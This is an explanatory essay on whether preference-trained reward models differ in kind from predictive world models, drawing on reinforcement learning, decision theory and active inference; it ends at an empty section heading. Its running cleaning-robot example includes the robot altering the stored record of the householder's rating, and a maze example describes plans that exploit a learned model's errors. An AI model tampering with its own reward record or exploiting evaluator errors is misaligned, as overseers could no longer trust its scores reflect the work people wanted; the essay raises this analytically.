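# Whether a reward model learned from human preferences differs in kind from a predictive world model

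## What a reward model and a world model each predict

A reward model is a learned function that scores an outcome or an answer. Engineers usually fit it to predict which of two options people prefer. A world model is a learned function that predicts an environment's next state or observation from the current one and an action. An agent choosing between courses of action can use a world model to estimate what each would lead to and a reward model to estimate how good that result would be.

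Neither world models nor reward models are new. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), points to an early control system by Schmidhuber whose controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on training language models after their initial training on text, Lambert writes that researchers had long used reward models as stand-ins for a reward that the environment would otherwise supply. Lambert adds that the modern form began as a tool for studying value alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what people want.

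A reward model and a world model are similar on the surface. Each is usually a neural network, learns from recorded examples and outputs a prediction. This raises the question of whether a reward model is just a world model that predicts somebody's judgement, or a different kind of thing. The answer matters to anyone who builds or assesses an agent, because methods that make a world model trustworthy, such as collecting more data or testing it on new cases, may not do the same for a reward model.

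### The parts of an agent

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect reward through its actions. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), gives the usual set-up, in which an agent and an environment interact in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, which includes everything about the past that affects the future. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is always a single number. The dynamics are the rules by which the environment moves from one state to the next, often written $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of next state $s'$ given state $s$ and action $a$.

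A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. It may be a lookup table, a trained network or a long search. A value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from a state onwards. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, treats rewards as primary and values as predictions of them. It adds that sensible decisions are based on values, because a state that gives no reward now may lead to states that give a lot. A planner is the part of an agent that compares possible courses of action and picks one before the agent acts.

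In an example from Sutton and Barto, a battery-powered office robot earns a reward of 1 for each empty can it collects and −3 if its battery runs flat and it has to be rescued. Apart from those two rewards, the figures here are invented. Suppose the charge is low, a search brings in two cans on average, and the battery survives nine searches in ten. The expected reward of one search is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. If the battery wears out until it survives only half the time, the expected reward falls to 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. If the battery stays good but the owner minds rescues ten times as much, at −30 each, it falls to 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 30 = −1.2. Searching now looks worse than staying put in both cases, because of a change in the dynamics in the first and a change in the reward in the second. Anyone who saw only the totals could not tell which had changed. Value functions also depend on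 both reward and dynamics, so it would be a mistake to use "value" and "reward" interchangeably when comparing a reward model with a world model.

The textbook formalism starts from a single function, $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, which gives the joint probability of the next state and the reward $r$. Summing over rewards gives the dynamics, and averaging over them gives the expected reward. The formalism therefore treats the reward as part of what the environment produces. Sutton and Barto argue that this is right because the reward defines the agent's task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. They treat the reward as external even when the machinery that computes it is inside the robot's or animal's body. Their boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, and the agent may know perfectly well how its rewards arise.

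Treating reward as something the environment supplies is mathematically sound, but it is a rather odd way to describe an agent working in a house or an office, where nothing gives off reward numbers. A designer chooses them, and the resulting standard of success seems to belong to the agent or its makers more than to the building. An agent that plans by imagining futures also cannot wait for the environment to reward a future that has not happened, so it needs something to score imagined states. In chess the rules provide the score, but for most things people want from a machine, nobody can write the scoring rule down, and designers have to learn it from data.

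### How each model learns

To fit a world model, engineers collect a record of transitions: the state the environment was in, the action the agent took and the state that followed. They then adjust the model's parameters, written θ, until the model gives as much probability as it can to what actually followed:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{t} \log p_{\theta}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Fitting a world model by maximum likelihood means minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed next state. Suppose a robot pushes a door ten times and it opens eight times. If the model's only parameter is the chance that a push opens the door, the average loss is lowest when that parameter is 0.8. The loss is then about 0.50, compared with 0.69 when the parameter is 0.5.

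World models used in practice are much larger, mainly because a robot receives camera images rather than a short list of states. In the usual arrangement, as Zidan and colleagues describe it, an encoder compresses the stream of observations into a latent state, which is the model's internal estimate of the situation, including what the sensors do not show directly. In the system that Ha and Schmidhuber built in 2018, the encoder turned images of 64 by 64 pixels into vectors of 32 numbers. A dynamics network then predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action. Because the predicted state has the same format as the input state, engineers can feed it back in with another action and repeat this for as many steps as they like. This produces an imagined trajectory, or rollout, in which errors accumulate from step to step.

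A reward model learns from a different sort of record. An evaluator, meaning the person or system whose judgements supply the labels, looks at two options and picks one. The record holds choices and no scores, so something has to connect the two. Most engineers use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring option A to option B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

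$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and $1/(1 + e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the evaluator would pick A about 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. As Lambert points out, only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predictions.

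Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the evaluator made. With $r_c$ for the score of the chosen option and $r_r$ for that of the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

If the evaluator picked A in the example, the loss is 0.31 and training slightly widens the gap between the scores. If the evaluator picked B, the loss is 1.31 and training makes a larger adjustment, lowering A's score and raising B's.

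Statistically, a reward model learns how often people choose A over B in the same way that a world model learns how often a door opens, though the notation makes the two look less alike. If eight of ten evaluators choose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores of A and B is the natural logarithm of 8/2, or about 1.39. The logistic function converts this gap to a probability of 0.8, and the average loss is 0.50, the same numbers as in the door example.

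After fitting, though, the two models are used differently. The user of the door model keeps using the probability. The user of the reward model normally drops the probability and keeps the score, because an agent needs to grade one outcome at a time and a probability of preference requires two. The score alone does not forecast any event. The fitting procedure introduced it to explain the choices, and the agent then treats higher scores as better.

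Some reward models do not learn from preferences. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which engineers use for tasks such as school mathematics. Each training solution is labeled 1 if it reached the correct answer and 0 if it did not, and the model learns to predict, at each token (a word or piece of a word), the probability that the solution is correct. It predicts a fact about arithmetic rather than anyone's preference, and people call it a reward model because of how they use its output.

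### Where the two sit in working systems

Training a language model on human preferences involves a reward model and usually no separate world model. The language model writes two answers to a prompt, and an evaluator picks the better one. Engineers fit the reward model to many such comparisons. The reward model is commonly a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal representation into a single number. The original language model, now called the policy, then writes new answers. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert describes the reward model as a learned replacement for the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning.

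The system has no learned world model because it doesn't need one. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token, so the next state is the old text with that token added to the end. How people will receive the finished answer is uncertain, and the reward model makes nearly all of the system's predictions about this and anything else outside the text. Once training is over, the policy can answer users without the reward model.

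A robot that plans by imagining outcomes divides the work differently. LeCun (2022), then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed separate modules, including a world model that predicts future states and a cost module that computes what he calls discomfort. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the agent tries to minimise it. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a perception module estimates the current state of the world and an actor module proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the resulting states, the cost module scores them, and the actor revises the sequence until it can lower the estimated cost no further. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, then repeats the process. Control engineers have long used this method, called model-predictive control. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based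 Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) identifies the learned world model as the key difference.

LeCun thus separates evaluation from prediction, but his cost module is not quite a reward model in the sense used above. One part, the intrinsic cost, is a fixed function that covers such things as damage to the robot, and Dawid and LeCun compare it to pain and hunger. The other part, the critic, is trainable and predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. The critic is therefore a value function, so it also depends on the dynamics. Culture, norms and other people affect the cost module by changing the critic. A builder who wanted the robot to follow a household's taste could replace the intrinsic cost with a learned reward model, but would lose the immutability that LeCun insists on.

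Researchers differ on whether a world model includes reward prediction. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, exclude the reward, as LeCun does. In their notation, the policy and the reward use the world model's predictions but are not part of it. Zidan and colleagues report that in model-based reinforcement learning, where agents learn a model of their environment and use it to choose actions, "world model" often covers both a transition function and a reward predictor. They also describe MuZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi with a learned model that predicts reward, value and policy but never reconstructs the board. *World Model for Energy Efficiency Maximization in Dynamic Metasurface Antennas* (2026) presents a controller whose world model has one shared latent state and separate output layers for observations, rewards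 and safety costs, all under one overall loss. Only the long-run estimates of reward and cost come from separate critic networks.

These are differences in how the models are implemented, and they do little to settle whether the models differ in kind. A reward predictor can share a network and a loss with a dynamics predictor, but this proves only that the two are compatible as software. The reward in the antenna case tracks energy efficiency, which depends little on opinion, so the case has little bearing on a reward model that stands in for a person's judgement.

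### The cleaning robot, and three ways to differ

A cleaning robot that finds a spill on a kitchen floor could, for example, mop it up, cover it with a rug, or leave it alone and alter the record that stores the household's rating of its work. The robot's world model predicts what each action would do to the floor, the look of the room and the record. Engineers fitted its reward model to the householder's past choices between pairs of cleaned rooms. Both models may be very accurate on all their training data, but the robot's choice still depends on details not given here, such as whether the reward model receives a photograph of the room, an estimate of the floor's true condition, or the number in the record.

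"Differ fundamentally" can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about reward models often have different meanings in mind.

One possible difference between a reward model and a world model is in form, meaning their inputs and outputs, architecture and training loss. The evidence so far suggests that this difference is small. A reward model returns a single number, while a world model returns a whole state or a distribution over states, but both learn by maximum likelihood and can be part of the same network.

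Another difference is what makes each model correct. If the robot's world model predicts that the floor will be dry after mopping and it stays wet, the model was wrong, regardless of anyone's opinion. A reward model can be wrong in the same way about the householder's next choice. But if it accurately predicts that she will rate the room with the rug as highly as the mopped one, its builder, who wanted a clean floor, may well still call it wrong. It is then unclear whether the fault lies in the model, the labels or the builder's decision to ask for ratings.

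The last sense concerns the models' roles. The world model predicts the consequences of the robot's actions, and the reward model ranks them. Reversing the sign of every score while leaving the world model unchanged would make the robot seek out spills and protect them. Improving the world model would make the robot better at getting whatever the scores favour, whether that is a clean floor or a high number in the record. However, a model's role is not always visible in the model itself. The householder is part of the robot's surroundings, so a good enough world model would predict her rating along with the state of the floor. Chu and colleagues include beliefs, goals and norms in what a world model may cover. The same network could therefore either predict her displeasure as one consequence among others or serve as the standard by which the robot chooses.

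On one view, a reward model is a world model of the evaluator because it predicts how one part of the world, a person or group, will respond to what they see. On the opposing view, the two differ in kind because a reward model's output specifies which outcomes the agent should bring about, and no prediction does that on its own.

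## Telling a prediction from a preference

The way philosophers usually distinguish wanting something from believing it can be applied to reward models. Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard example in 1957. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys, so the two lists could contain exactly the same words. If the man buys margarine when his list has butter on it, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes down butter when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the record.

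Beliefs are like the detective's record, and desires are like the shopping list. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, a short guide to the literature, describes beliefs as functioning to represent the world accurately and desires as functioning to make the world fit them. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Michael Smith's 1987 paper *The Humean Theory of Motivation* proposes a test to replace the metaphor. Roughly, when a person perceives that something is not so, a belief that it is so tends to disappear, while a desire for it to be so tends to persist and to move the person to bring it about.

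Suppose the cleaning robot's reward model, fitted to ratings out of ten, outputs 7 for a photograph of the mopped kitchen, but the householder rates the room 4. During training, engineers treat the gap as the model's error and adjust its parameters to move the output towards 4, as one would correct a belief. When the robot uses the scores to choose actions, a gap between two scores changes what it does instead. If the kitchen scores 2 with the spill and would score 7 mopped, the robot mops and the parameters stay the same. The score is a prediction of people's ratings in both settings, and it becomes preference-like only when an agent uses it to choose actions.

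On the Humean view, a prediction alone can never lead to action. As Law describes it in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, a person will not act without a separate desire, whatever they believe. LeCun's design makes a similar separation between its world model and its cost module. Smith also argued that no single mental state could have both directions of fit. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, this argument confuses what a person believes with what they want. Someone who believes that racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, not to change whether racism is wrong.

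The objection also helps clarify reward models. The robot's reward model predicts the householder's rating, but the robot is supposed to clean the room. The same component can therefore serve as both a prediction and a preference without contradiction, provided that what it predicts differs from what the robot pursues. If the robot pursues the rating itself, altering the stored record satisfies its goal as well as mopping does.

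Smith's test has a weakness when applied to machines. A weather model with frozen parameters keeps forecasting sunshine when it rains, but nobody considers its forecast a desire. Gregory (2012) argues in *Changing Direction on Direction of Fit* for understanding direction of fit in normative terms, which suits engineered systems better. On this account, the test is what somebody ought to correct when the output and the world disagree, whether or not the system corrects itself.

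### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Lewis (2009), in *Desire as belief*, the online reprint of a 1988 paper, argues against the kind of view an engineer might adopt to avoid giving the robot a separate preference. On such a view, the robot's world model could include facts about what would be good, and the robot could want each outcome exactly as much as it believed the outcome to be good. Lewis agreed with Hume that "we are moved entirely by desire", and used decision theory to state and refute one version of the opposing view.

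Write $P(A)$ for an agent's degree of belief in a proposition A, and $V(A)$ for how desirable the agent finds it. Let Å, pronounced "A-halo", be the proposition that A would be good. The desire-as-belief thesis requires, for every A, that

$$V(A) = P(Å)$$

and that this goes on holding as the agent learns. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, gives a clear account of the refutation, which Lewis simplified in a second paper in 1996.

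Let A be "the hall gets mopped tonight". Lewis adds a premise, called invariance, that learning A is true does not change how desirable A is. Under the thesis, A's desirability before the agent learns A is $P(Å)$, the probability that mopping would be good. Afterwards it is $P(Å \mid A)$, the probability that mopping would be good given that it happens. By invariance these must be equal, so learning that the hall gets mopped can give the agent no evidence about whether mopping it would be good.

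This independence can hold at one moment and fail at the next. Suppose A (the hall gets mopped tonight) and Å (it would be good if it did) are independent and each have a probability of 0.5, so that each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. A trustworthy neighbour then says that at least one of them is true. That rules out the case in which both are false, and by Bayes' rule the other three now have a probability of 1/3 each. Å is true in two of those three cases, so $P(Å)$ rises to 2/3. But Å is true in only one of the two cases where A is true, so $P(Å \mid A)$ is still 1/2. According to the thesis, learning that the hall gets mopped would lower the desirability of mopping from 2/3 to 1/2, which would violate invariance. The agent must therefore give up the thesis, invariance or Bayes' rule, and Lewis gave up the thesis.

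Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reply that Lewis should have examined invariance more closely. They treat each possible world as a pair, with all the physical facts in one part and all the facts about value in the other, and multiply the probabilities of the two parts. Learning something purely physical then never changes any belief about what is good, so it poses no problem for desire as belief. The neighbour's remark is different because it combines the mopping with the goodness of mopping. Where facts and values are correlated like this, Bradley and List see no reason to insist on invariance. They agree with Lewis that three claims cannot all be true: that desire always equals belief in desirability, that learning a proposition never changes the desire for it, and that truth and desirability are sometimes correlated. But they doubt that anyone would plausibly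 assert all three.

Their construction is consistent, but it would be a strange way to build a robot. The householder's ratings are physical events, and in this construction no physical event is evidence about what is good, so the robot could not learn from them. To do so, it would have to give up invariance and start with an assumption connecting ratings to goodness, which the ratings themselves could hardly supply.

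*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) presents a stronger objection to invariance: it conflicts with the decision theory Lewis was using, which is Richard Jeffrey's. In that theory, a proposition's desirability measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. Someone who already believes a proposition learns nothing from being told it is true, so its desirability must move towards a neutral point as its probability approaches 1.

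The same paper still rejects the simple thesis, for another reason. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat. Saving Ann would almost certainly be good, so the thesis sets the desirability of saving her near 1. Saving both is about twice as desirable, but a probability cannot exceed 1. An outcome reward model has the same limitation as a measure of quality, because two answers that are almost certainly correct will both score near 1, even if one is much better. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that desire should equal expected goodness, which allows for degrees of goodness.

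Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, accept Lewis's proof but point out that it holds Å fixed while the agent's beliefs change. If "good" means something like "I approve of it", then the content of Å depends on the agent's own state of mind, and the two sides of the equation may remain equal as the agent's beliefs change. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. Hájek and Pettit answer that it succeeds even if it is easy. A robot could not use this reply if its Å were "the householder would approve of A", since the meaning of that proposition doesn't depend on the robot's probabilities.

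There is a simpler way out for the robot. Choose one fixed proposition G, for instance that the householder is satisfied this evening, and set

$$V(A) = P(G \mid A)$$

Learning A cannot change this number, because the number already assumes A. Campbell reports that Lewis did not try to refute this version. Lewis associated it with the claim that all rational agents pursue one objective good, but an engineer needs only one robot to pursue G. Nissan-Rozen (2015) later proved, in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, that the thesis holds only in trivial cases given three other reasonable conditions. The formula by itself is consistent, since it satisfies Jeffrey's rules by ordinary probability theory.

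So an agent can choose its actions using only conditional forecasts, and Lewis's result does not rule this out. It is less clear that belief has replaced desire in such an agent. Its world model also forecasts whether the cat will be asleep, and nothing in the forecasts identifies G as the one to maximise.

### The same choices from different beliefs

The argument so far has assumed that each agent has one set of probabilities and one set of desirabilities. Jeffrey's theory puts this in doubt. In an earlier theory by Leonard Savage, as *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* explains, probabilities belong to states of the world and utilities to consequences, which Savage took to be distinct kinds of thing. Jeffrey assigned both to the same objects. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, sets out the rule that connects them. If A and B cannot both be true,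 then

$$V(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

Desirability is thus an average weighted by probability. The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out how far an agent's preferences determine the two functions, and the answer is that they often don't. Given one pair P and V that fits the agent's preferences, another pair fits them equally well:

$$P'(X) = P(X)\,(cV(X) + d), \qquad V'(X) = \frac{aV(X) + b}{cV(X) + d}$$

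The four constants must meet three conditions. The quantity $ad - bc$ must be positive, because zero would rank all propositions equally and a negative value would reverse their order. The factor $cV(X) + d$ must be positive for every proposition with positive probability, so that no probability becomes negative. It must also equal 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

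If two equally likely states have desirabilities of 1 and −1, and $a = 1$, $b = 0$, $c = 0.5$ and $d = 1$, then the factor is 1.5 for the good state and 0.5 for the bad one.

| | Good state | Bad state | Either state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Original desirability | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| New probability | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| New desirability | 2/3 | −2 | 0 |

The ranking is the same in both versions. An agent with the original pair thinks the two states are equally likely and minds the bad one as much as it welcomes the good one. An agent with the new pair thinks the good state is more likely, but minds the bad one three times as much as it welcomes the good one. Any value of $c$ between −1 and 1 meets the conditions here, so the preferences in this example are compatible with any probability for the good state strictly between 0 and 1.

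To see why the trick works, we can draw each proposition as an arrow from a common origin, with its probability as the horizontal distance and its probability times its desirability as the vertical distance. The slope of the arrow is then the proposition's desirability. When two propositions exclude each other, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their two arrows. The transformation stretches or tilts the whole picture without reflecting it, so it preserves these sums and keeps the arrows in the same order by angle. Preferences depend only on that order, so the transformation leaves them unchanged, and where to draw the probability axis is partly a matter of convention.

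This is standard decision theory. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, state that preferences in Jeffrey's framework do not determine a single probability function, and Hájek and Pettit mention the same freedom in their footnotes. They conclude that even the equation $V(A) = P(Å)$ can hold in one description of an agent and fail in another equally valid one. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an online discussion of Savage and Jeffrey, mentions two ways to restore uniqueness. If desirability has no upper or lower bound, $c$ must be 0, because any other value would make some probability negative. Alternatively, the theorist can treat the agent's judgements of which of two things is more likely as basic data, alongside its preferences.

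The alternative probabilities can look odd when they are applied to actions. Suppose the robot finds a spill that is equally likely to be water or wet varnish. Mopping has a desirability of 1 if the spill is water and −0.5 if it is varnish, while waiting has −1 and 0.5. Before the robot decides, mopping and waiting are equally likely, and the choice is independent of the kind of spill. Mopping then has an average desirability of 0.25 and waiting −0.25. With the same four constants as before, these become about 0.22 and −0.29, so mopping still wins. But the probability of water is now 67% given mopping and 29% given waiting, which makes the robot's choice evidence about what had already been spilled.

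Jeffrey's theory allows such beliefs, but an engineer with access to the world model can check them. The engineer logs a few hundred spills and counts how many were water when the robot mopped and how many when it waited. If half were water in both cases, then 67% and 29% are bad forecasts, however well they fit the robot's choices. *Measurement of Subjective Probability* distinguishes decision-theoretic methods, which infer beliefs from choices and preferences, from epistemic methods, which rely on relations among the beliefs themselves. The Jeffrey–Bolker freedom is a problem for decision-theoretic methods. It matters most when outsiders can observe only a system's choices, and much less when the system has a separate world model whose outputs people can read and score.

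Learning does not reveal which description is wrong, even though evidence should change beliefs and leave goals alone. If both agents in the table learn the same proposition and update by Bayes' rule, their new probabilities and desirabilities are again related by a transformation of the same form, and they keep making the same choices. For each agent, evidence changes the probabilities but not the desirabilities of fully specified worlds. Both descriptions therefore separate belief from desire, though they draw the boundary in different places. This result supports the claim that the boundary cannot be located from choices alone. It gives much weaker support to the claim that belief and desire are the same kind of thing.

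Goals can change too, and decision theory can accommodate this. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) extend the Jeffrey–Bolker framework so that an agent can refine its values as well as its beliefs, and they prove a theorem about the value of doing so. Even within this single formalism, learning what one values is different from learning a fact about the world, such as what was spilled.

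### Goals written as probabilities

Some researchers design agents whose goal is expressed as a probability from the start. Their methods treat planning as inference. The agent assumes a good outcome and infers which actions led to it, instead of searching for the action with the highest reward.

In control as inference, the designer adds an artificial yes-or-no variable to the model, $\mathcal{O}_t$, which stands for "the action at step $t$ was optimal". *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021) gives the usual definition:

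$$p(\mathcal{O}_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t, a_t))$$

Reward is then the logarithm of a probability. Since no probability exceeds 1, the designer first shifts the rewards so that none is above zero. The agent then infers which actions are likely given $\mathcal{O}_t = 1$, as though it had observed success.

Suppose the reward depends only on the floor's final state and is 0 for a clean floor and −2.3 for a dirty one, so that the probabilities of success are 1 and about 0.1. The world model predicts a clean floor with probability 0.9 if the robot mops and 0.2 if it waits. The chance of success is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 for mopping and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 for waiting. If the robot was equally likely to mop or wait, the probability that it mopped, given success, is 0.91/(0.91 + 0.28), or about 76%.

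In the same calculation, the probability of a clean floor given mopping and success is 0.9/0.91, or about 99%, although mopping really works nine times in ten. The 99% is correct if success is assumed, but it is a poor forecast. A designer who feeds it back into planning will get a robot that takes risks on the assumption that they will succeed. The designer can avoid this by inferring the actions while holding the dynamics at their original values, which requires knowing which part of the model is a forecast.

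Active inference, which began as a theory of the brain, comes about as close as any approach to treating a goal and a forecast as the same sort of thing. The designer expresses the goal as a probability distribution, called a prior preference, over the observations the agent is to bring about. In the version in *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), the agent has no explicit reward function. Its model of the environment extends into the future, the designer attaches a prior preference over future observations, and ordinary inference on the extended model yields the actions. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) describes the symmetry between beliefs and preferences as constitutive of agency in this framework.

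Prediction and preference are mathematically connected. *Active inference* (2019), a comparison with reinforcement learning, notes that one can read a reward function as the logarithm of a prior preference, or the reverse. Like Bradley–Terry scores, these log-preferences are fixed only up to an added constant. In the earlier example, scores of 2 and 1 gave a 0.73 chance that the evaluator would pick answer A. In active inference, the same 0.73 could be the weight that the designer gives to A in the preferred distribution. It could also be a forecast that A will happen, and one cannot tell which it is from the number alone.

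*Active inference* also points out that matching a distribution differs from maximising reward, so a shared notation does not guarantee the same behaviour. In the floor example, rewards of 0 and −2.3 correspond to a preferred distribution in which the floor is clean about ten times in eleven. An agent maximising expected reward would choose a method that always left the floor clean, while an agent that only tried to match the distribution would prefer one that left it dirty one time in eleven. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) shows that one version of active inference is a special case of control as inference, and questions whether preferences should be expressed as a desired distribution at all.

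Researchers disagree about how much active inference and control as inference differ. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives a formulation of control that is equivalent to active inference. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) traces the difference to how each method encodes goals. Control as inference keeps an accurate model of the world and conditions it on success, so reward stays outside the model. Active inference writes the goal into the model as a prior, which produces a biased model that mixes accurate perception with reward.

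The effect of the bias depends on which calculations it enters. Suppose the robot's battery is full or low equally often, and a sensor gives a reading that is three times as likely when the battery is low. The probability that the battery is full is then 25%. If the designer's preference for a full battery, written as 0.9, replaced the true base rate of 0.5 in this calculation, the result would be 75%, and the robot might set off across the house with a low battery.

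A more general test is whether evidence should change the number. Suppose the number 0.91 is attached to "the floor is clean in the morning", and the floor is dirty on eighty of a hundred mornings. If 0.91 was a forecast, the agent should revise it to something near 0.2. If it was a goal, the dirty mornings are a reason to mop more, but not to change the number, because facts can't refute a preference. An agent that revised its goal as if it were a forecast would end up aiming for a dirty floor four mornings out of five, and would count its existing results as success. Inference can handle both kinds of number in the same calculation, but the designer still has to specify which kind should be revised from observations.

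A designer can still learn the preferred distribution from data. *Active inference* mentions agents that learn their own preferences by learning over priors, and *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* fits the distribution to data from experts and derives a reward from it. The fitting procedure can be the same as for a forecast. A distribution fitted to the robot's own mornings describes what usually happens in this kitchen, while one fitted to mornings in a well-kept kitchen gives the robot something to aim for.

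## Choosing what to predict and who supplies the labels

Before collecting any data, the builder of the cleaning robot has to decide whether a model should predict the next state of the kitchen or a verdict on it, and whether the labels will come from people or from a record of what happened. Verdicts usually come from people and states from recordings, but engineers can combine the choices in other ways. People discussing reward models and world models often overlook this and treat the two decisions as one.

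People ranked answers for InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2022, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Ha and Schmidhuber's world model learned from recorded images of a game. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) trains a world model using comparisons like those used for InstructGPT, asking which of two imagined movements is more realistic. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model called ForeCritic to pick the better of two computer programs, and gets the labels by running the programs.

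| | Labels from people | Labels from recorded events |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts a verdict | InstructGPT's reward model, fitted to rankings of answers | ForeCritic, which Lee and colleagues fitted to the test scores of programs |
| Predicts the next state | RENEW, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed for human comparisons but have tried only with simulated ones | Ha and Schmidhuber's world model, fitted to recorded game images |

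The outcome reward models that Lambert describes belong with ForeCritic, because arithmetic settles whether a solution is correct. The table also separates two explanations of why reward models might be special. RENEW should share their peculiarities if the reason is that humans supply the labels, whereas ForeCritic should if the reason is that the model predicts a verdict.

### People judging what is realistic

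In ordinary preference learning, the score in the Bradley–Terry loss is a number that the network outputs. Bhamidipaty and colleagues replace it with the logarithm of the probability that the world model gives to a whole trajectory τ:

$$\ell_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \log p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad P(\tau^0 \succ \tau^1) = \sigma\big(\ell_\theta(\tau^0) - \ell_\theta(\tau^1)\big)$$

The first formula is the same sum that engineers maximise when they fit a world model to recorded transitions. The second is the Bradley–Terry model, unchanged. Suppose a robot drives at a wall, and its world model assigns a probability of 0.6 to passing through and 0.2 to stopping. The logistic function of the difference between two log probabilities equals the first probability divided by the sum of both, so the second formula gives a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%, that an annotator will find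 stopping more realistic. If the annotator chooses stopping, the loss is 1.39, and training makes stopping more likely relative to passing through.

An ordinary reward score can be shifted by an arbitrary constant, but the log-likelihood cannot, because the probabilities of all possible next states must add up to 1.

Comparing outcomes for realism has a drawback when the environment involves chance. If a door opens on eight pushes in ten, a sensible annotator asked whether opening or sticking is more realistic will choose opening every time. Training would then push the predicted probability of opening towards 1. To recover 0.8, annotators would have to choose sticking one time in five, which is a strange thing to ask of them. Comparisons of realism are therefore better suited to correcting blatant impossibilities, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues mean to do, than to learning precise probabilities.

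They use a maze to show why the question put to annotators matters. One imagined route reaches the goal in 3 steps by passing through a wall, and another takes 7 steps to go around it. An annotator asked which route does the task better may well pick the shorter one. A reward model trained on that answer would encourage model exploitation, the search for plans that score well only because a learned model is wrong about them. Asked which route is more realistic, the same annotator would pick the longer one. The maze is a drawing and not an experiment, but it's a good argument for deciding exactly what annotators should judge before hiring any.

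Learning dynamics from comparisons takes much more data than learning them from observed transitions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained world models from scratch on small grid puzzles and needed about 1 million preferences to reach errors comparable to those from 1,000 observed transitions. A comparison supplies at most one bit, while an observed transition on a 5×5 sliding-tile board reveals the position of every tile. The thousand-to-one ratio is rough, since on that board the million preferences gave a much lower error than the thousand transitions (0.01 against 0.66). In the game 2048, the only one of the four puzzles with chance in its rules, both methods ended with an error of about 1.2.

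The RENEW method starts from a world model that already works fairly well and uses the labels where that model is likely to be wrong. Three networks learn from recorded transitions, and the recordings probably gave poor coverage where the networks' predictions disagree most. RENEW starts more of its imagined transitions there, collects comparisons, retrains the networks and measures the disagreement again.

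On 10×10 mazes, RENEW used 1,600 labels to raise the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number of labels on random starting points raised it to 93.2%. On 20×20 mazes, the gap shrank to 94.9% against 93.2%, which is within the margin of error. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 labels on random starting points made the pretrained model worse, while RENEW improved it. But random starting points did better than RENEW in one version of a simple driving task.

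Every label in these experiments came from a synthetic oracle, a program that knew the true next state and chose whichever prediction was closer to it. Nobody has yet shown that RENEW works with people, who get tired and make mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge that with such an oracle their method amounts to a diluted form of supervised learning. As evidence that people could supply the labels, they cite WorldModelBench, a test of video generators in which human annotators reliably identified physical violations, producing 67,000 annotations.

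Even with human annotators, RENEW's world model would be a reward model only in its loss function. Suppose the householder judges that a mopped floor dries in a minute, and a camera shows that it takes an hour. The engineer should discard her label and use the camera's recording. If she prefers a rug to bare tiles, no recording of the floor can prove her wrong, although she might change her mind if she learned what was under the rug. Both labels are one person's choice between two pictures, but only the first concerns a matter of fact, so human labelling alone does not make a model's output a preference.

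### Recorded results judging which option is better

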